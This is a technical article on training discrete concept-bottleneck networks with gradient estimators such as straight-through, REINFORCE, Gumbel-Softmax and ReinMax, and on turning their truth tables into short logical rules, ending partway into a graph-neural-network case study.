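Some theory also covers deterministic thresholds, but only for small networks under strong assumptions. *Stability and Generalization of Straight-Through Estimators for Training Two-Layer Quantized Neural Networks* (Ying, 2026) studies a two-layer network with hard thresholds. In one special regime, straight-through training takes exactly the same steps as a standard gradient method on a convex loss, where training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Beyond Discreteness* (2025) proves that training a two-layer network with binary weights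 and normally distributed inputs converges to the best weights, given enough examples. In its experiments, the guarantee failed for a broader class of inputs. When some labels were wrong, the weights repeatedly reached the best values and then left them. Neither result covers an argmax over concepts.

### Signs that it is failing

The best-documented problem is that values keep flipping. Most of the evidence comes from quantisation, which stores a network's weights at low precision to save memory and computing time. During training, the network rounds its weights in the forward pass and uses the straight-through estimator in the backward pass, so a weight can oscillate between two rounded values just as p oscillates around 0.5. In *Overcoming Oscillations in Quantization-Aware Training*, Nagel, Fournarakis and colleagues (2022) found that lowering the learning rate in a simple test problem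 made the oscillations smaller but no less frequent.

They also found the problem in MobileNetV2, an image classifier, when they restricted its weights to 3 bits, or eight possible values. Near the end of training, many weights were still jumping between neighbouring values, and a large share lay at a rounding boundary. The jumps corrupted the running averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. Recomputing these averages after training raised accuracy from 65.0% to 69.5% and reduced the standard deviation across three runs from 1.23 points to 0.04. Freezing weights during training if they flipped too often raised accuracy further, to 70.3%.

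Flipping can also disturb otherwise stable parts of the network. In *Quantization-Aware Pre-Training with Constrained Empirical Weight Distribution*, Yang and Aamodt (2026) give an example with two rounded parameters. Each time the first flips, the gradient on the second changes direction, so some steps undo the progress of others. In a concept model, a "bone spur" value that kept flipping for the same x-ray could similarly disrupt the training of other concepts. It would also keep moving the x-ray to a different row of the truth table, so rules extracted a few training steps apart could disagree.

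Yang and Aamodt detect the problem by measuring how often a value crosses a rounding boundary and then crosses back, and what share of values lie very close to a boundary. Both measures are easy to adapt to concepts by running the same held-out inputs through the network at intervals. The first becomes a count of how often each hard concept switches back and forth, and the second becomes the share of scores near 0.5, or of inputs whose top two scores are nearly tied. Some switching is normal early in training, while the network is still learning its concepts, but switching that continues after the loss has stopped falling is a bad sign.

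The flip rate and the share of values near a boundary are most useful together. Yang and Aamodt note that the flip rate depends on the learning rate and drops to zero if the learning rate does, even if many values are still at a boundary. Since learning rates usually fall towards the end of training, a lower flip rate may only mean that the network has almost stopped learning. The share of values near a boundary does not have this problem.

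A more direct test is to compare the straight-through gradient with the exact one, which is feasible if the discrete variables have few enough combinations of values. Liu and colleagues did this for a network with four sampled variables of eight categories each, which gives 4,096 combinations. For a deterministic concept model, a simpler check is to take one photograph, try each wing colour while keeping the other concepts fixed, and record the loss. If the straight-through gradient regularly points towards colours that give a higher loss, the approximation is failing for that concept.

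One remedy is a penalty that pulls values away from the boundaries. Nagel and colleagues penalised the squared distance between each weight and its rounded value, and warned that too strong a penalty also blocks useful changes. Applied to a concept score, this would work much like the entropy penalty and could also lock in mistakes.

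## Choosing a gradient estimator

Another remedy is to replace the straight-through estimator. The alternatives differ in bias (how far the average estimate is from the exact gradient), variance (how much estimates vary between random draws) and the amount of computation they need. All the estimators below assume that the network draws each concept at random according to its scores, so they estimate the gradient of the expected loss.

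### The score-function estimator

The score-function estimator, also called REINFORCE, uses the loss but not its slope. The network draws a one-hot vector z, computes the loss L(z) and estimates the gradient on the logits a as

L(z) × d ln P(z)/da = L(z)(z − v)

where P(z) is the probability of drawing z and v is the vector of softmax scores. If the network draws brown wings, the update lowers brown's logit in proportion to the loss. Colours with high losses get pushed down harder, so over many draws the best colour wins. The estimator is unbiased because category i comes up with probability vᵢ, and vᵢ × d ln vᵢ/da equals dvᵢ/da, which gives back the exact gradient.

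Single estimates can be far off, however. In the earlier test problem, a yes-or-no concept b has loss (b − 0.45)². If b is 1 with probability p = 0.5, the estimate is 0.151 when b = 1 and −0.101 when b = 0. These average to the exact gradient, 0.025, but each is at least four times too large in magnitude, and the sign is wrong half the time.

A common fix is to subtract a baseline B from the loss, which gives (L(z) − B)(z − v). This adds no bias as long as B doesn't depend on the draw. With the average loss of 0.2525 as the baseline, both estimates become exactly 0.025. A baseline helps less in a large model. If a network draws 112 bird attributes at once, a single loss reflects all of them, and the other 111 add noise to the update for "red wings". Liu and colleagues note that other sources of randomness in a network make the problem worse.

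REINFORCE works even when the loss has no gradient. Sornwanee studies problems in which the loss is defined only for discrete outputs, where straight-through methods are especially unreliable. A concept model that looked up its answer in a fixed table would be an example of such a problem.

### Gumbel-Softmax and its temperature

Gumbel-Softmax moves the randomness into noise that doesn't depend on the network's parameters. For each category, it draws a number u between 0 and 1, computes g = −ln(−ln u) and adds g to the logit. The category with the largest total wins with exactly its softmax probability. Replacing this argmax with a softmax at temperature τ gives a soft vector

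s = softmax((a + g)/τ)

Suppose the wing scores are 0.5 for red, 0.3 for brown and 0.2 for black, and the noise happens to be 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Brown wins the draw, and the soft vector depends on the temperature:

| Temperature τ | Red | Brown | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

Plain Gumbel-Softmax passes s to the label predictor, so training uses soft concepts. The straight-through form of Jang and colleagues passes the one-hot vector z instead, so the concepts stay hard even at a high temperature. It computes the gradient as ∇L(z) · ds/da.

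Lowering the temperature makes the gradient noisier. For a yes-or-no concept with soft value s, the derivative ds/da is s(1 − s)/τ. It never exceeds 0.25 at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.1 it reaches 2.5 for the few draws that land near the boundary and is almost zero for the rest.

In plain Gumbel-Softmax, the bias disappears as τ approaches 0, which compensates for this noise. The straight-through form doesn't have that guarantee, as *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) points out, although it avoids the plain version's steep trade-off between bias and variance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Di[M]O*, also conclude that some bias remains at any temperature unless the scores are already one-hot. Their proof gives an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't show how large the bias is in a particular model.

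For a single yes-or-no concept at a very low temperature, only draws close to the boundary contribute to the gradient, and half of them fall on each side. The expected gradient therefore approaches p(1 − p) times the average of the slopes at b = 0 and b = 1. For the loss (b − 0.45)², that average is (1.1 − 0.9)/2 = 0.1, which equals the true difference in loss between b = 1 and b = 0. For |b − 0.45|³, the average slope is 0.15 but the true difference is about 0.075, so the bias makes the gradient about twice as large as it should be.

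Noise can be a more serious problem than bias when one random choice feeds into the next. In *Gradient estimators for parameter inference in discrete stochastic kinetic models*, Burger, Kofler and colleagues (2026) simulated two kinds of molecules that bind and separate, drawing one reaction at each step. At low temperatures, the variance of the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax gradient grew exponentially with the number of steps, and in extreme cases the standard deviation reached about 10¹⁰. The variance of REINFORCE grew only linearly. A model that predicts some discrete concepts from others also has a chain of dependent random choices, unlike one that draws all its concepts at once.

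### REBAR and Gumbel-Rao

REBAR reduces the noise of REINFORCE without adding bias. It uses a control variate, a second random quantity that rises and falls with the REINFORCE estimate and whose average is easier to work out. Subtracting the control variate removes the noise the two share, and adding back its average keeps the estimate unbiased. Wang and Bui explain that the best weighting of the control variate reduces the variance to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the two quantities, so a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance.

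REBAR's control variate is the loss on a soft vector. After drawing z, it draws new Gumbel noise from among the values that would also have produced z, and computes a soft vector s̃ from it. The estimate is

[L(z) − ηL(s̃)](z − v) + η dL(s)/da − η dL(s̃)/da

where η sets the strength of the correction. Because s̃ is close to z, L(s̃) is usually close to L(z), and the first bracket is small. The last two terms add back the average of what the first term subtracts. The price is that the label predictor has to process three vectors instead of one, and it has to accept soft concepts during training.

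Gumbel-Rao applies a similar idea to straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. Many different noise values lead to the same choice of brown, and each gives a different ds/da. Gumbel-Rao averages over them:

∇L(z) · E[ds/da | z]

Averaging over the noise with z held fixed leaves the estimator's expectation unchanged and cannot increase its variance. There is no exact formula for the average, so programs estimate it from, say, 100 extra draws of noise. The label predictor still runs only once, because all the draws share the same z. *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), which introduced the method, notes that straight-through estimators are not known to be unbiased for any gradient, and averaging does not remove any bias they have.

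Wang and Bui put the typical slowdown at about a factor of three. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. When Liu and colleagues used 1,000 draws on an image model, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 5.4 seconds instead of 5.2, but peak memory rose from 13 megabytes to about 600.

### ReinMax

Where the straight-through estimator uses only the slope at the drawn category eⱼ, ReinMax, which Liu and colleagues introduced, averages the slopes at eⱼ and eᵢ:

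L(eᵢ) − L(eⱼ) ≈ ½[∇L(eᵢ) + ∇L(eⱼ)] · (eᵢ − eⱼ)

This seems to require a backward pass for every category. But each category comes up in some of the draws, so a single draw can supply its own slope with a suitable weight. Gourevitch and colleagues write the estimator as

½[diag(v) − vvᵀ + (z − v)(z − v)ᵀ] ∇L(z)

For a yes-or-no concept, ReinMax multiplies the slope by (1 − p)/2 when b = 1 and by p/2 when b = 0, whereas the straight-through estimator multiplies it by p(1 − p) in both cases. ReinMax therefore gives extra weight to rare values. It takes about as much compute as the straight-through estimator.

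In the test problem, the average slope of 0.1 equals the true difference in loss, so the expected ReinMax gradient is

p × (1 − p)/2 × 1.1 − (1 − p) × p/2 × 0.9 = 0.1 p(1 − p)

which is exact for every p. At p = 0.2, where straight-through training pushes the wrong way, the estimators compare as follows:

| Estimator | Estimate if b = 1 (20% of draws) | Estimate if b = 0 (80%) | Average | Standard deviation |
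|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 0.176 | −0.144 | −0.080 | 0.128 |
| REINFORCE | 0.242 | −0.041 | 0.016 | 0.113 |
| REINFORCE, average loss as baseline | 0.064 | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| ReinMax | 0.440 | −0.090 | 0.016 | 0.212 |

The exact gradient is 0.016. ReinMax's estimates have the right average but the most scatter, and REINFORCE with a baseline is clearly the best choice for this problem. This fits Liu and colleagues' results on larger problems, where REINFORCE and its refinements did better with few variables or large batches of data, and ReinMax did better on harder problems. They suggest this is because REINFORCE uses only the loss, a single number, from each draw, whereas ReinMax uses a vector of slopes.

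ReinMax is exact for quadratic losses because the slope of a quadratic changes at a constant rate, so its average slope between two points equals the average of the slopes at those points. For other losses, these two averages can differ. For example, the S-shaped loss σ(20(b − 0.5)) rises from almost 0 to almost 1 as b goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at both ends is only about 0.001. ReinMax and the straight-through estimator would both underestimate the gradient about a thousandfold. A label predictor that switches sharply between answers could produce such a curve.

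An even more accurate rule would need more information. Simpson's rule, for instance, uses the slope halfway between two categories, but Wang and Bui object that the loss should only receive one-hot vectors. Another option requires second derivatives, which take too much computation for large networks.

### Reducing the noise of ReinMax

Wang and Bui measured gradient noise in a discrete autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few discrete codes and rebuilds the image from them. After 50 epochs of training, the sample standard deviation of the gradient was 7.400 for ReinMax and 2.733 for the straight-through estimator.

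They traced the difference by rewriting ReinMax as a combination of two straight-through gradients. One uses the ordinary scores v, and the other uses the average of v and the drawn vector z, which changes with every draw and causes most of the noise. ReinMax-Rao replaces this noisier gradient with a Gumbel-Rao gradient. This lowers the variance but adds some bias, because the Gumbel-Rao gradient has a different average from the one it replaces.

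ReinMax-CV keeps the noisy part and uses straight-through Gumbel-Softmax as a control variate. It subtracts a multiple of that estimator's gradient and adds the same multiple of the Gumbel-Rao gradient. In theory, these two terms cancel on average, so the bias stays the same. However, the Gumbel-Rao code omits one of the ways the noise depends on the logits, and in practice ReinMax-CV falls between ReinMax and ReinMax-Rao in both bias and variance.

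The next table gives the training loss (lower is better) in three of the six settings that Wang and Bui tested on images of handwritten digits, along with the range of best temperatures across all six:

| Estimator | 4 variables, 8 categories each | 8 variables, 64 categories | 30 variables, 10 categories | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-through | 136.4 | 114.0 | 136.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
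| Straight-through Gumbel-Softmax | 127.6 | 103.9 | 99.8 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Gumbel-Rao | 125.7 | 112.5 | 102.3 | 0.3–2.0 |
| ReinMax | 125.1 | 101.1 | 98.5 | 1.3–1.5 |
| ReinMax-Rao | 125.3 | 100.2 | 98.6 | 0.7–1.0 |
| ReinMax-CV | 124.9 | 100.7 | 98.1 | 0.7–1.3 |

ReinMax-Rao had the lowest loss in the two settings with the most categories per variable. ReinMax-CV had the lowest loss in three of the others, and plain ReinMax in one. But the two new methods never improved on ReinMax by as much as one unit, while the straight-through estimator's loss was more than ten units higher than ReinMax's in every setting. One of the straight-through results looks doubtful, because the loss for 30 variables was 136.7, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 112.6 in the same setup.

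The ranking of estimators also changes with the task. When Gourevitch and colleagues steered a generative model towards valid Sudoku solutions, the straight-through estimator did much worse than ReinMax. When they steered an image generator towards a text prompt, the straight-through estimator was among the best and ReinMax was far behind. The shape of the loss may explain part of this. ReinMax is exact for the Sudoku penalty, which is quadratic because it sums the squared errors in the digit counts. The image loss is computed through two large neural networks and is far from quadratic.

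None of these experiments used a concept bottleneck model, and most trained autoencoders. An autoencoder's codes can take on any meaning that helps rebuild the image, but a concept model's code for "red wings" has to keep representing red wings. Where human concept labels exist, they also provide a separate, exact gradient, which should make the choice of estimator less important. The autoencoder results are a better guide for concepts that the network has to learn without labels, but still an indirect one.

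### Practical choices

If the concepts have few possible combinations, no estimator is necessary. The program can compute the expected loss exactly by running the label predictor once for each combination, then backpropagate as usual. The image network, which usually takes the most computation, runs only once. Three wing colours require three runs of the label predictor, and ten yes-or-no arthritis concepts require 1,024, which is manageable if the label predictor is small.

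For the 112 bird attributes, full enumeration is impossible, but a program can vary one attribute at a time and keep the drawn values of the others. The gradient on that attribute's logit is then

p(1 − p)[L(b = 1) − L(b = 0)]

This is unbiased and takes 113 runs of the label predictor per photograph: one for the original draw and one for each changed attribute.

When even that takes too much computation, ReinMax is a sensible first choice for sampled concepts, with the straight-through estimator as a comparison. REINFORCE with a baseline is worth trying if there are few concepts or if the label predictor has no usable gradient. A designer can check an estimator's noise by holding the data and parameters fixed, repeating the estimate many times and measuring the spread, as Wang and Bui did with 1,024 draws.

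Sampling should help most when the network has to learn its own concepts. With a plain argmax, a prototype that never has the highest score is never passed to the label predictor. The label predictor then can't learn how to use that prototype, and the prototype's gradient is not very informative. With sampling, a prototype with a score of 0.3 is chosen in 30% of draws. The case for sampling is weaker if the concepts are already learned from human labels, or if one score is close to 1 and the other prototypes are rarely drawn. Switching to argmax shortly before training ends, rather than afterwards, gives the label predictor time to adapt.

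The right temperature depends on the estimator. In straight-through Gumbel-Softmax, a lower temperature reduces bias, and Liu and colleagues recommend values of 1 or below. About 0.5 is a reasonable starting value, with a higher one if the gradients become erratic. For ReinMax and the plain straight-through estimator, Liu and colleagues recommend 1 or above. When they replaced Gumbel-Softmax with ReinMax in a program that searches for network designs, they kept the temperature at 1 throughout instead of lowering it from 10 to 0.1, as the original program did.

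## Building the truth table and reducing it to a rule

Once concepts and outputs are 0s and 1s, a program can tabulate them and turn the table into a rule. But if the table had a column for each of the 108 bird attributes that Barbiero and colleagues use, every clause would contain 108 literals. The table therefore needs to be limited to the few concepts that matter for each class. Barbiero and colleagues select these concepts with an entropy-based layer while the network trains.

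### The entropy-based layer

The layer sits at the start of the label predictor, where the concept scores come in. Each class has its own copy, so the rules for an albatross and a blackbird can use different concepts. Within one copy, the relevance of concept j is the total size of the weights that lead from it to the next neurons:

γⱼ = Σₕ |Wₕⱼ|

A softmax with temperature τ then makes the concepts compete for shares of relevance that add up to 1:

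αⱼ = e^(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ e^(γₗ/τ)

Dividing each share by the largest one gives a gate rⱼ between 0 and 1. The layer multiplies every concept score by its gate, and the next neurons receive

h = W(r ⊙ c) + b

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose the relevance for severe arthritis is 3.0 for a narrowed joint space, 2.8 for a bone spur and 1.0 for calcium deposits. At τ = 0.7, the gates are 1, 0.75 and 0.06, so calcium deposits have little effect on the output.

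Training minimises

L + λ Σᵢ H(αⁱ)

where L is the ordinary classification loss, αⁱ holds the relevance shares for class i and H is their entropy. The penalty is lowest when one concept has all the relevance, so a concept keeps a large share only if it helps the network classify. A more common way to make a network ignore inputs is an L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights. Barbiero and colleagues compared the two on a toy problem in which a class depended on two of four features. With the L1 penalty, one irrelevant feature still had a gate of about 0.99, while the entropy penalty brought it close to zero.

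After training, the program applies a threshold of 0.5 to the gates, the concept scores and the network's output. It then builds an empirical truth table, which leaves out concepts with gates below 0.5. Each input adds one row with its remaining concept values and the network's output for the class. Unlike a textbook truth table, this one can repeat some rows and lack others.

The temperature strongly affects the number of columns. Since rⱼ equals e^(−(γ_max − γⱼ)/τ), a concept keeps its column only if its relevance is within 0.69τ of the highest. This margin is about 0.5 at τ = 0.7 and 3.5 at τ = 5. Barbiero and colleagues used both temperatures, depending on the dataset.

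### From rows to a rule

Each distinct row with output 1 becomes a clause, and OR joins the clauses. Using all of them can make the rule long and sensitive to odd cases. Suppose 60 inputs support one clause, 25 support another and one supports a third. The program starts with the best-supported clause and adds the others in order of support for as long as the rule's accuracy on a validation set improves. It will probably leave out the clause supported by only one input. *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), which describes a wider family of networks that yield rules through truth tables, compares keeping such clauses to overfitting.

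Because this procedure chooses clauses by accuracy, it may drop a clause that correctly describes one of the network's mistakes. Someone looking for such mistakes should instead add clauses as long as fidelity improves.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in 2021. The networks had to predict whether intensive-care patients would recover, whether a country was an electoral democracy, whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and which of 200 species a bird belonged to. In the table, rule length is the average number of literals in a class's formula:

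| Task | Entropy-based network, accuracy | Ordinary network, accuracy | Decision tree, accuracy | Extracted rules, F1 | Rule length | Tree's rule length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% | 3.5 | 66.6 |
| Democracy | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 89.9% | 3.1 | 30.2 |
| Even or odd | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 50.0 | 47.5 |
| Birds | 93.0% | 93.1% | 81.6% | 95.2% | 3.7 | 45.9 |

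The entropy-based layer barely reduced accuracy, and its rules were very short for three of the four tasks. One rule classifies a bird as a yellow-headed blackbird if it has a yellow forehead and mainly black plumage. The comparison with decision trees is less clear because the researchers limited the trees' height to keep their rules from getting even longer, which may have lowered the trees' accuracy. Another rule learner, Bayesian Rule Lists, had slightly higher F1 scores than the extracted rules on all four tasks. But its rules had between 9 and 1,352 literals, and it took about three days on the bird task, compared with three minutes for the entropy-based network.

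The short rules were not very stable. Barbiero and colleagues trained each network five times on different parts of the data and measured how often the same concepts reappeared in the rules. The score was 100% for digits, but 46% for democracy, 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care. When several concepts carry similar information, different training runs may produce rules that use different ones.

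Rules for different classes can also conflict, since each class has its own copy of the layer. For intensive care, one set of formulas was:

recover = NOT liver disease AND NOT stroke AND NOT malignancy

not recover = malignancy OR (high age AND NOT normal first-day fluids)

An old patient with none of the three illnesses but an abnormal amount of intravenous fluid on the first day fits both rules. A younger patient with a stroke but no malignancy fits neither. Averaging the F1 scores of the classes does not show how often either case occurs, so anyone who wants to use the rules as a classifier should count the overlaps and gaps separately.

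### Shortening the rule

Take the rule "at least two of A, B and C". It has four positive rows, so the first version has 12 literals:

(A AND B AND C) OR (A AND B AND NOT C) OR (A AND NOT B AND C) OR (NOT A AND B AND C)

Two clauses can merge if they differ only in whether one concept is negated, like the bone spur in the arthritis rule. The clause for row 111, where all three concepts are present, can merge with each of the others:

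| Rows | Concept that drops out | Merged clause |
|---|---|---|
| 111 and 110 | C | A AND B |
| 111 and 101 | B | A AND C |
| 111 and 011 | A | B AND C |

Using row 111 three times is allowed, because repeating a clause in an OR changes nothing. The result has 6 literals:

(A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C)

"Exactly two of A, B and C" is true only in rows 110, 101 and 011. Any two of these rows differ in two places, so no clauses can merge, and the rule keeps all 9 of its literals. Excluding the case where all three are present makes the rule longer, even though it leaves fewer positive rows.

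The Quine-McCluskey algorithm does this systematically. It merges every pair of clauses that it can, then repeats this on the results until no more merges are possible. The clauses left over are called prime implicants, and removing another literal from any of them would make it cover a row whose output is 0. The algorithm then looks for the smallest set of prime implicants that covers every positive row. In the example above, all three are necessary, but the rule (A AND B) OR (NOT A AND C) has a third prime implicant, B AND C, which can be dropped because the other two cover all its rows. *DenseQMC* (2023), which presents a fast program for finding prime implicants, points out that joining all of them with OR already gives a correct rule that may be short enough.

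The computation needed to simplify a truth table grows quickly with the number of concepts. Each concept can appear in a clause as it is, appear negated or be absent, so k concepts allow 3^k different clauses. That is 81 for 4 concepts, 59,049 for 10 and about 3.5 billion for 20. Selecting the smallest set of prime implicants is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The entropy penalty therefore keeps tables small enough to simplify exactly, as well as making rules easier to read.

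For larger tables, programs such as Espresso look for a short formula, but not necessarily the shortest. *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses both approaches to convert a trained language model into logic. It simplifies tables of a few hundred entries exactly. For wide tables with noisy outputs, it keeps only clauses that the data support beyond the noise, which makes the rules shorter but no longer exact.

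### Rows that contradict each other

A table built from soft concepts can contain the same row with different outputs. Suppose a network answers yes when two scores add up to more than 1.6:

| Scores | Sum | Row | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.90 | 1.45 | (1, 1) | no |
| 0.95 and 0.90 | 1.85 | (1, 1) | yes |

The best a rule can do is give each row the output that most of its inputs have. Its fidelity is then

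(1/N) Σᵣ max(yesᵣ, noᵣ)

where N is the number of inputs and yesᵣ and noᵣ count the two outputs in row r. For example, if 40 of 100 inputs share row (1, 1) and the network answers yes to 30 of them, the best possible fidelity is 90%, even if the other rows are consistent. This number is easy to compute before any simplification, and it shows whether a low fidelity is due to the table or to the way the program chose clauses.

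The basic procedure in *Logic Explained Networks* writes a clause for every row in which at least one input has output 1, rather than taking a majority vote. A row with one output of 1 and 99 outputs of 0 therefore still gets a clause. Leaving out rare clauses doesn't necessarily help, because a common clause can also fit many inputs that the network rejects. Checking each clause on a validation set is a better safeguard.

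If the network itself receives hard concepts and the table includes every concept that affects the output, all inputs in a row give the same output and the contradictions disappear. The entropy-based layer leaves out concepts with gates below 0.5, but a concept with a gate of 0.4 can still affect the output. Suppose a network outputs yes when A + B + 0.4C is above 1.2, and the table has no column for C. An input with only A and an input with A and C both fall in the row (1, 0), but the network outputs no for the first, which scores 1.0, and yes for the second, which scores 1.4.

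A remedy is to disconnect the weak concepts from the network, as *Logic Explained Networks* does in its μ network. Halfway through training, this method deletes the connections from every concept whose weights are small compared with those of the strongest concept, then continues training the rest of the network. With hard inputs, the remaining columns completely determine the output.

Evidence from bird photographs suggests that information beyond the discretised concepts can affect a network's predictions. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) assigned each photograph to the species whose concept code was closest to the photograph's discretised concepts. These assignments approximated the networks' predictions well, but the networks were more accurate.

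### Rows that never occur

Suppose that no input in the dataset contains A, B and C together. The rows 110, 101 and 011 have output 1, the rows with fewer concepts have output 0, and row 111 is missing. If the program gives missing rows output 0, it produces "exactly two". If it can give them either output, it produces "at least two", because that rule is shorter. Both rules have perfect fidelity on the data, but they give opposite outputs for any new input that contains all three concepts.

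Circuit designers call a truth-table row a "don't-care" if its output may take either value. Li and colleagues treat every input combination missing from their data as a don't-care. *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (2026) does the same with Espresso, and states that the resulting rule's output on these rows is unconstrained.

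The even-or-odd task shows how much difference don't-cares can make. Its rule for even digits has 50 literals because each of its five clauses mentions all ten digits, for example "two, and not zero, and not one" and so on. But each image shows one digit, so a perfect concept predictor would produce only 10 of the 1,024 possible rows. With the others as don't-cares, two different rules need just 5 literals each:

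even = zero OR two OR four OR six OR eight

even = NOT one AND NOT three AND NOT five AND NOT seven AND NOT nine

If a smudged digit scores 0.45 for "two" and 0.45 for "seven", thresholding gives a row of zeros. The first rule then outputs "not even" and the second outputs "even". For a row with both "two" and "seven" present, the first rule would output "even" and the second "not even".

Letting a rule cover unseen rows can help it generalise and make it shorter. *Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020) points out that a formula with one clause per positive row memorises the data, because it outputs 0 for every other input. Dropping a literal extends a clause to similar inputs, which often have the same label. In *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (2023), adding don't-cares made rules much shorter without reducing accuracy. Some of the don't-cares came from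 background knowledge and others from one-hot coding, which makes certain combinations impossible.

Rows that can't occur when the network is in use are safe to treat as don't-cares, but rows that are only rare are riskier. In the bird data, Barbiero and colleagues give all photographs of a species the same attribute labels, so the labels contain at most 200 distinct rows out of about 3 × 10³² possible ones. A rule with three or four literals only has to tell a species apart from the other 199, so a bird from a species outside the dataset could easily fit it.

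The network usually still produces an output for missing rows, and a simplified rule may contradict it. *ReducedLUT* (2024) deliberately replaces a trained network's values for combinations absent from the training data with whatever values compress best, to save space on computer chips. For an explanation, it makes more sense to fill in the missing rows by running the network on them. With ten hard concepts and no influence from dropped ones, running the label predictor on all 1,024 combinations gives a complete truth table with no contradictory rows. The outputs for unfamiliar combinations may still be poor, because the network never trained on them, but the rule will at least match them. When this isn't possible, a program can store the observed rows and warn the user when a new input isn't among them.

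### Reading rules from weights

A truth table treats the label predictor as a black box and records only its inputs and outputs. Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, avoid the table by designing a layer, called TELL, whose weights translate directly into a rule. The layer computes

y = σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

with hard inputs and no negative weights. The output exceeds 0.5 exactly when the weights of the concepts that are present add up to more than −b. The rule is therefore an OR over all the smallest sets of concepts whose weights pass that total. AIhub's *TELL* (2025) gives an example with weights 5, 2 and 2 and a bias of −2.5. The first concept is enough on its own, and the other two are enough together, so the rule is x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃). To allow negated concepts, the layer also receives 1 − x for every concept x.

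With three weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the layer computes "at least two of A, B and C", but no single layer of this kind can compute "exactly two". The weighted sum would have to be higher when two concepts are present than when one or three are, but on average it changes by the same amount with each added concept. Stacked layers can compute "exactly two", and the program can then combine their rules by substituting each layer's rule into the next layer's.

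Finding the sets can take exponential time. To shorten the search, the program sorts the weights, stops extending a set as soon as it passes the total, and ignores very small weights, which the network has already removed during training. The resulting rule can still be very long. For example, a layer with 20 equal weights that needs at least 10 concepts is easy to describe in words, but its DNF has 184,756 clauses.

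TELL also learns a separate threshold for each input. Ragno and colleagues tested this with five random features between 0 and 1 and the following rule:

(x₁ > 0.5 AND x₂ > 0.2) OR (x₁ > 0.5 AND x₃ > 0.7)

The best TELL network recovered the true rule almost exactly, with thresholds of 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. Four methods that use truth tables and a fixed threshold of 0.5 were also tested, and the best network from each gave the rule "x₁ > 0.5". That rule is right for 93% of inputs, so it would be hard to tell from accuracy alone that it omits two of the three relevant features.

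Ragno and colleagues also repeated the four tasks of Barbiero and colleagues, with 15 runs for each method. They measured fidelity as the F1 score between the rules and the network's predictions:

| Task | TELL | μ network | Entropy-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 96.2% | 91.2% | 71.5% |
| Democracy | 97.6% | 97.5% | 87.4% |
| Even or odd | 99.98% | 99.9% | 41.0% |
| Birds | 98.0% | 94.8% | 97.6% |

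The three networks' accuracies were within 2.5 percentage points of one another on every task. TELL's fidelity is below 100% because the comparison uses the network's final choice among the classes, while each rule describes only one class. Ragno and colleagues report perfect fidelity for the individual outputs. The mathematical guarantee requires inputs of exactly 0 or 1, but TELL's learned thresholds produce values that are only close to 0 or 1.

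The intensive-care task already has hard inputs, so soft scores can't explain the entropy-based network's low fidelity there. The more likely causes are dropped concepts that still influence the output and clauses that the program left out. The μ network, which disconnects the concepts it drops, did much better with the same kind of table. It also nearly matched TELL on two other tasks, so truth tables can produce faithful rules if the network suits them.

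The 41% result for even and odd digits is harder to explain, since Barbiero and colleagues reported 99.6%. The different definitions of fidelity may explain part of the gap. The results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, so the method may depend heavily on its settings or on chance.

Prototypes were a harder test because their scores are soft and 0.5 is not a natural threshold for them. With 768 prototypes from an existing bird classifier, TELL reached 95% fidelity, the entropy-based network 92% and the μ network 76%. The μ network was the most accurate of the three, at 84.8% compared with 82.3% for TELL.

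All these methods use concepts or prototypes as the columns of the truth table. *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses hidden neurons instead. The method selects the neurons that contribute most to a class, learns a threshold for each and builds rules from the resulting 0s and 1s. To interpret a neuron, it finds image regions whose removal switches the neuron off, and a person names what those regions show. One rule for a standard image classifier recognised dogs by their nose, legs and ears. The method needs no concept labels, but the meaning of each literal then depends on how well the name fits the neuron.

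## A full case: logical rules for a graph neural network

Azzolin and colleagues combine most of the techniques described so far in GLGExplainer. It takes a trained graph neural network, sorts pieces of the input graphs into a few discrete concepts, and writes a logical rule for each class. The published results were good, but two groups with competing methods later reported much lower scores for it.

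A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a vector, updates it several times using the vectors of neighbouring nodes, and pools the results to classify the whole graph.

Azzolin and colleagues explained three such networks. The first classifies the 1,000 artificial graphs of the BAMultiShapes dataset, each a random graph that may have houses, grids or wheels attached. A graph belongs in class 1 if it has exactly two of the three shapes, and in class 0 otherwise. The second network predicts whether a molecule causes genetic mutations, using the 4,337 molecules of the Mutagenicity dataset. The third uses face-to-face contacts that wearable sensors recorded in a geriatric ward in Lyon over four days in 2010. It predicts whether a member of staff is a doctor or a nurse from the contacts around that person.

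### From graph to rule

GLGExplainer works in six steps:

1. A separate program, PGExplainer, scores each edge by its importance to the network's answer. The edges with high scores form one or more connected pieces, called local explanations.
2. A small second graph neural network turns each piece into a vector of ten numbers.
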